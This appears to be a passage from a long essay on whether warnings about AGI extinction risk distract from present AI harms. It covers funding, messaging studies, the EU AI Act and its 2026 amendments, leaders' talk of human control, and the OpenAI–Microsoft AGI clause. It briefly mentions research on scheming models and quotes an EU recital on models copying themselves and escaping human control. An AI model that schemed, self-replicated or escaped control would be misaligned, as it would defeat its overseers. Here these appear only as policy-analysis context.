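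### Money and researchers' time

The most detailed look at money and public interest is an analysis that someone working in AI governance posted on a forum for effective altruists in late 2023. The writer admits to being closer to the safety side, so would presumably be pleased to find no distraction, but the analysis includes some evidence of it.

Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose after the spring of 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. Grants to organisations that work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

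These increases don't rule out distraction, because ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything to do with AI. Without the talk of extinction, the grants might have grown even more. The writer tried to allow for this with a statistical model and found that interest in existential risk had no clear effect on most of the other topics. It seemed to reduce searches about copyright and increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. But the model assumes that nothing outside it affects both kinds of interest, which the writer concedes is false.

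The third premise looks weak for private donors. Someone who gives money to prevent human extinction probably wouldn't otherwise pay for an audit of a bank. The premise is more plausible for researchers, since a doctoral student who spends four years studying scheming models can't spend those years studying welfare software.

### Time in government

Legislators have limited time to consider any technology, so it is reasonable to worry that talk of AGI distracts from present harms. The clearest example is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. This division of labour is sensible if those other bodies do deal with them.

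In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction claim into premises and found most of them unsupported. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The team points out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This is good evidence that talk of extinction didn't drive present harms out of policy. The veto is weaker evidence about where attention went, because legislators had already spent time on the bill.

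Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased text from training data might help with present harms but do little about existential risk.

Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, once accepted the argument that talk of AGI distracts from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the argument had held up for policy either, since campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts while refusing to work together.

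In other political debates, present harms may compete for attention with AI's benefits rather than with AGI. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that committees on AI in US states discussed its risks in far less depth than its benefits. The risks they did raise included privacy, misuse and lost jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work, and found that lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of what they said about threats. The study covered only work, so it can't show how much time those parliaments spent on extinction.

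Promises about AGI, as well as warnings, may distract people from present harms. Eric Schmidt, for example, has promised that AGI will solve climate change. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the effect of frightening headlines, and I know of no comparable test of whether promises make people care less about those harms.

### Which warnings make people act

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously now think it is a poor subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, argue that three years of such warnings have not produced a lasting movement. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect an AI takeover with their own lives.

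The third reason is the most convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those stories are also about death, but any parent can imagine it happening in their own family.

In a direct test of messages, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 groups of four messages, drawn from a set of 18, and chose the most and least compelling in each group. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Each subject had only three messages, so one badly written sentence could lower its average, as happened with mental health. The method also shows only which messages people prefer. A message can come last and still persuade some people, and a compelling one may not lead anyone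 to act.

On 22 October 2025, the day after the test ended, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, so warnings about superintelligence can attract support. But signing takes only a minute, and nobody knows how many people would have signed a similar statement about jobs. The statement partly follows Trippenbach and colleagues' advice, since its list of dangers starts with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with extinction.

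A British trial in 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. A technology founder's essay, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores seem to be relative to the most effective topic, so the 14 doesn't mean 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for regulation. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because they could see how it might happen.

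Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no messages about the environment, and people may find a warning about jobs compelling without thinking that a petition would save their own jobs.

The same essay compares two campaigns from early 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a march in London, its biggest protest so far. In a small town in Pennsylvania, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre, and the developers' plan failed. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because marching takes more effort than signing, and the townspeople were defending their own neighbourhood. But the essay also counts more than 800 American groups opposed to data centres, and no campaign about extinction has nearly as many.

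If warnings about extinction hold so little of the public's attention, they can't be taking much of it away from present harms. They may have more influence on politicians. The essay credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. Critics who worry about distraction therefore have more reason to be concerned about parliament than about the public.

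Campaigns about present harms could also help people who fear AGI. In *Mobilising against two existential threats*, Bello (2026) urges protesters to target data centres because he regards both climate change and AI as threats to humanity. Blocking enough data centres would slow the training of more powerful models, whatever the protesters' reasons. But many protesters want lower electricity bills and less noise, and a company could meet both demands while continuing to build AGI.

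## The two pictures in law, contracts and company aims

Governments and companies sometimes have to put their picture of AI into binding documents. Bory and colleagues found that policy documents' descriptions of AI are "strong in the framing and weak in the detail". The opening pages tend to present AI as a vast outside force, while the rules deal with particular systems and uses.

Some policy documents describe AI in grand terms. A 2021 draft report by a European Parliament committee suggested that AI could be thought of as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. Britain's AI strategy of the same year mentioned the possible emergence of full AGI. When a German parliamentary commission turned to actual applications, however, it discussed finding patterns in lung scans and in records of people's movements during a pandemic.

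But few of the grand passages describe strong AI. Bory and colleagues concede that the "fifth element" doesn't fit the usual meaning of the term. They also quote China's 2017 AI plan, which expects AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and say that such language attributes cognition to machines. But the phrase refers to the cognition of the people being watched, and a narrow program that scores social media posts could at least attempt to track it.

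Their grand opening statements and restrained rules also come mostly from different documents. The European Union's AI Act contains both, so it is a fairer test.

### A law organised by use

The Act begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose but are not binding by themselves. Recital 4, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies" that benefits the whole range of industries and social activities. This description is enthusiastic, but much more modest than calling AI a fifth element.

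The rules the European Commission proposed in 2021 do fit the pattern. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the Act as product safety law at heart, since it treats AI systems as products that have to be made safe. It sorts them by what people use them for:

- **Prohibited practices.** The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases.
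- **High-risk uses.** The law's list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, is organised by area, such as biometrics, education, employment, border control and essential services. Credit scoring is on it. Providers have to check their training data, document how the system works and make it possible for a person to oversee it.
- **Uses that require openness.** A chatbot's provider, for example, has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.
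- **Everything else.** A spam filter has almost no new duties.

Under this scheme, the same statistical method can be unregulated when a garage uses it to predict demand for spare parts and high-risk when a bank uses it to judge loan applicants. This works well for narrow AI but less well for a language model, which might be used both to write a birthday poem and to sort job applications.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

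The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the EU's AI Act. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The model doesn't have to match a person at any of these tasks, so it can be general-purpose in law without being AGI.

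The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable tests, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or effects are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

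A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments it is trained on, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion values on 15 trillion fragments would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion fragments would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A company that finds a more efficient training method could build a more capable model and stay below the threshold. This is probably why crossing it creates only a presumption, which a company can contest, and why the Commission can designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. The threshold also applies only to general-purpose models, so a chess program trained with ten times as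 much computation would not be covered.

Bory and colleagues say that the Act's account of risks and harms has no "clear reference to strong AI narratives". This is true of the passages they cite, the article on high-risk systems and Annex III, but they overlook Recital 110, which explains systemic risk. The risks it lists include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models copying themselves or training other models. Bory and colleagues treat fear of losing human control as part of the strong narratives, so by their own standard the recital clearly refers to them.

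The recital is worded cautiously, attributing these concerns to "international approaches" and listing them in the same sentence as biological weapons, hacking, discrimination and disinformation. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics could each find their main worry in it.

The recital also affects binding duties. Companies whose models pose systemic risk have to test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and the recital helps to establish which risks they have to look for. This is almost the reverse of the pattern that Bory and colleagues found, because the Act opens modestly and the idea of AI escaping control comes in much later, attached to a chapter with legal force.

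### What applies at the end of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its date as 8 July, and another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), reports that it came into force on 27 July. These are the main dates, from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026:

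| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

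The duties for credit scoring were in the original plan and were due to apply from August 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models was added late but already applies. Someone refused a loan by a program therefore has to wait another year for these protections, while the maker of a model like GPT-6 Astra already has duties on loss of control.

The high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards they depend on were late, though it looks as if concern about advanced AI had displaced concern about present harms. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models and instead points companies to a code of practice, so the chapter on those models depended less on unfinished standards.

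The amendment also narrowed one of the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a "safety component" should now mean only a system that could harm people's health and safety or damage property.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that these changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, in which case companies will face the same excessive demands in December 2027. If the demands are reasonable, though, the delay leaves people unprotected for 16 months.

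Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more worried about how the idea of existential risk influences lawmakers. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the 2023 warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes that risk very seriously, became chair of one of the groups drafting the code of practice. They also cite the California bill vetoed in 2024, aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

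These examples show that the picture of uncontrollable AI has reached lawmakers. Other examples in the paper are less convincing. For instance, it says that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen wants AI to advance faster.

### What leaders said and what candidates talked about

Political leaders often used the language of control in late 2026. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, which is close to the central event in *AI 2027*.

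Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. This remedy is more ordinary than the warning, and a bank could apply most of it to its loan program. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law, so for now the warning doesn't bind anyone.

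After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the White House's new term for AI, so we can't tell much about the dialogue's subject from its name.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*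 (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement he described.

People can easily agree on "human control" partly because the term can mean different things. It might mean that nobody should build a machine that could overpower its makers, or that an officer should approve each target a narrow program selects. A government could ensure that officers approve every target without doing anything to prevent someone from building such a machine.

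In that month's US congressional elections, candidates of both parties campaigned instead on lost jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly.

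None of the three campaign subjects requires AGI, but not all of them involve narrow AI. The chatbots that worry parents are general enough to discuss anything a child brings up, which is a large part of the worry.

The ballot measures had legal force, unlike the leaders' statements. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited bills, water use and air pollution.

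### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, AGI was also a term in a commercial contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, in return for access to its technology. OpenAI wanted AGI to benefit everyone, so it agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". If it achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through its public versions:

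| Version | Who or what decided whether AGI existed | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | A profit test of about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel verifies it | Several of Microsoft's rights would end, but not its licence to models |
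| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the first version, OpenAI's own board would determine when the company had "attained AGI" (Fortune, 2024), and that decision could have ended a partner's rights to future technology. The only public standard was the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the board would have had to interpret without an agreed way to measure it.

It also mattered who was on OpenAI's board because, as a Substack history by enlightenedspectator points out, whoever controlled the board at any given time had the authority to declare AGI. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days with a reconstituted board. Microsoft, which had no advance warning of the dismissal, got a non-voting observer's seat on the new board.

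The second version used a profit threshold instead of judgement. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder presents this threshold as an addition to the charter's standard rather than a replacement for it.

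Either way, the test had little to do with intelligence. A machine could do most human work and still fail the test if rival companies sold equally good machines and competition kept prices low. The test protected investors, since Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, in which Microsoft aimed for a return not far below the reported threshold.

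Because AGI was undefined and so much money depended on it, the term was likely to cause disputes. When OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional company in 2025, it needed Microsoft's consent. Landymore reports in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI, and that OpenAI was considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft. The title is a phrase Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had used about companies that announce they have reached AGI. Each company's opinion about AGI suited its position in the negotiations, so both opinions are hard to rely on, even if they were sincere.

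The third version brought in outsiders. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A positive verdict would have had these effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

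The clause was originally meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's commercial asset. It had already lost much of that purpose, because Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI.

Four serious definitions of AGI lead to different conclusions about Astra, so the expert panel would have had a hard decision to make, with billions of dollars depending on it. In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but neither the statement nor the October announcement disclosed that definition.

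Two months later the companies gave up on the idea. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take those words to mean the AGI clause is gone.

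The companies had tried a board, a sum of money and a panel before settling on dates, which nobody can dispute. The EU's lawmakers faced a similar problem and chose a count of arithmetic operations, but they kept a way to correct it when it misses a dangerous model. The new contract has no terms that depend on what OpenAI builds. OpenAI says the change provides "long-term clarity", and it surely does. But if OpenAI builds something before 2032 that can do most human work, Microsoft will have a licence to it, which the 2019 clause was supposed to prevent.

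The change also meant that announcing AGI had far fewer consequences. In March, a formal declaration would have sent the matter to the panel. A little over four months after the change, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for the company's mission. The article sensibly does not infer a motive from the order of events, since companies rewrite contracts for many reasons.

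### AGI as a company's purpose

AGI was OpenAI's stated aim before it was a term in any contract. Elon Musk, one of its founders, testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against the company that in the early days Google had all the money, computers and talent, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said he had accepted the idea of a profit-making arm with a limit on profits, on the understanding that it would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". His account isn't neutral, because he was suing over this history.

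A new organisation with less money than Google needed another way to attract researchers, and building AGI for everyone's benefit is a more inspiring aim than building a slightly better search engine. The term "AGI" had already helped scattered researchers find one another in the 2000s, and it could also help a company bring researchers together. A vague aim is useful for this because people who imagine quite different machines can all support it.

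The aim also explained why OpenAI needed so much money. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says the founders set up a nonprofit, found that ego and goodwill weren't enough, and created a profit-making arm in 2019. OpenAI still describes its structure in these terms, saying the 2025 reorganisation lets it raise capital and "attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission", while the nonprofit foundation keeps control.

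Critics think the mission is a means of raising money. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a Verge article, treats AGI as a hypothetical finish line that helps companies attract investment. Bareis and colleagues similarly say that alarming claims bring well-known industry figures attention, political power and venture capital.

Both accounts could be true, since people can believe in a goal and also find it useful. But Microsoft's behaviour suggests that a company can invest without believing in AGI. It stayed in the partnership while reportedly doubting that OpenAI would ever achieve AGI, and its 2023 plans set a target for returns, as they would for any other investment. By October 2025 its stake was worth about $135 billion. The promise of AGI may matter more to employees and later investors, but I know of no study that has measured this.

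The term "AGI" may not matter much. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids it and talks about "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Anthropic has had no trouble recruiting researchers or raising money with that picture.

OpenAI's leaders differ on how close the company is to its aim. Huxiu collected three assessments they gave within about ten days around Astra's launch. Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era, while Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Altman told *Time* that it wasn't quite there, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI, a judgment that a panel would have had to confirm under the 2025 contract.
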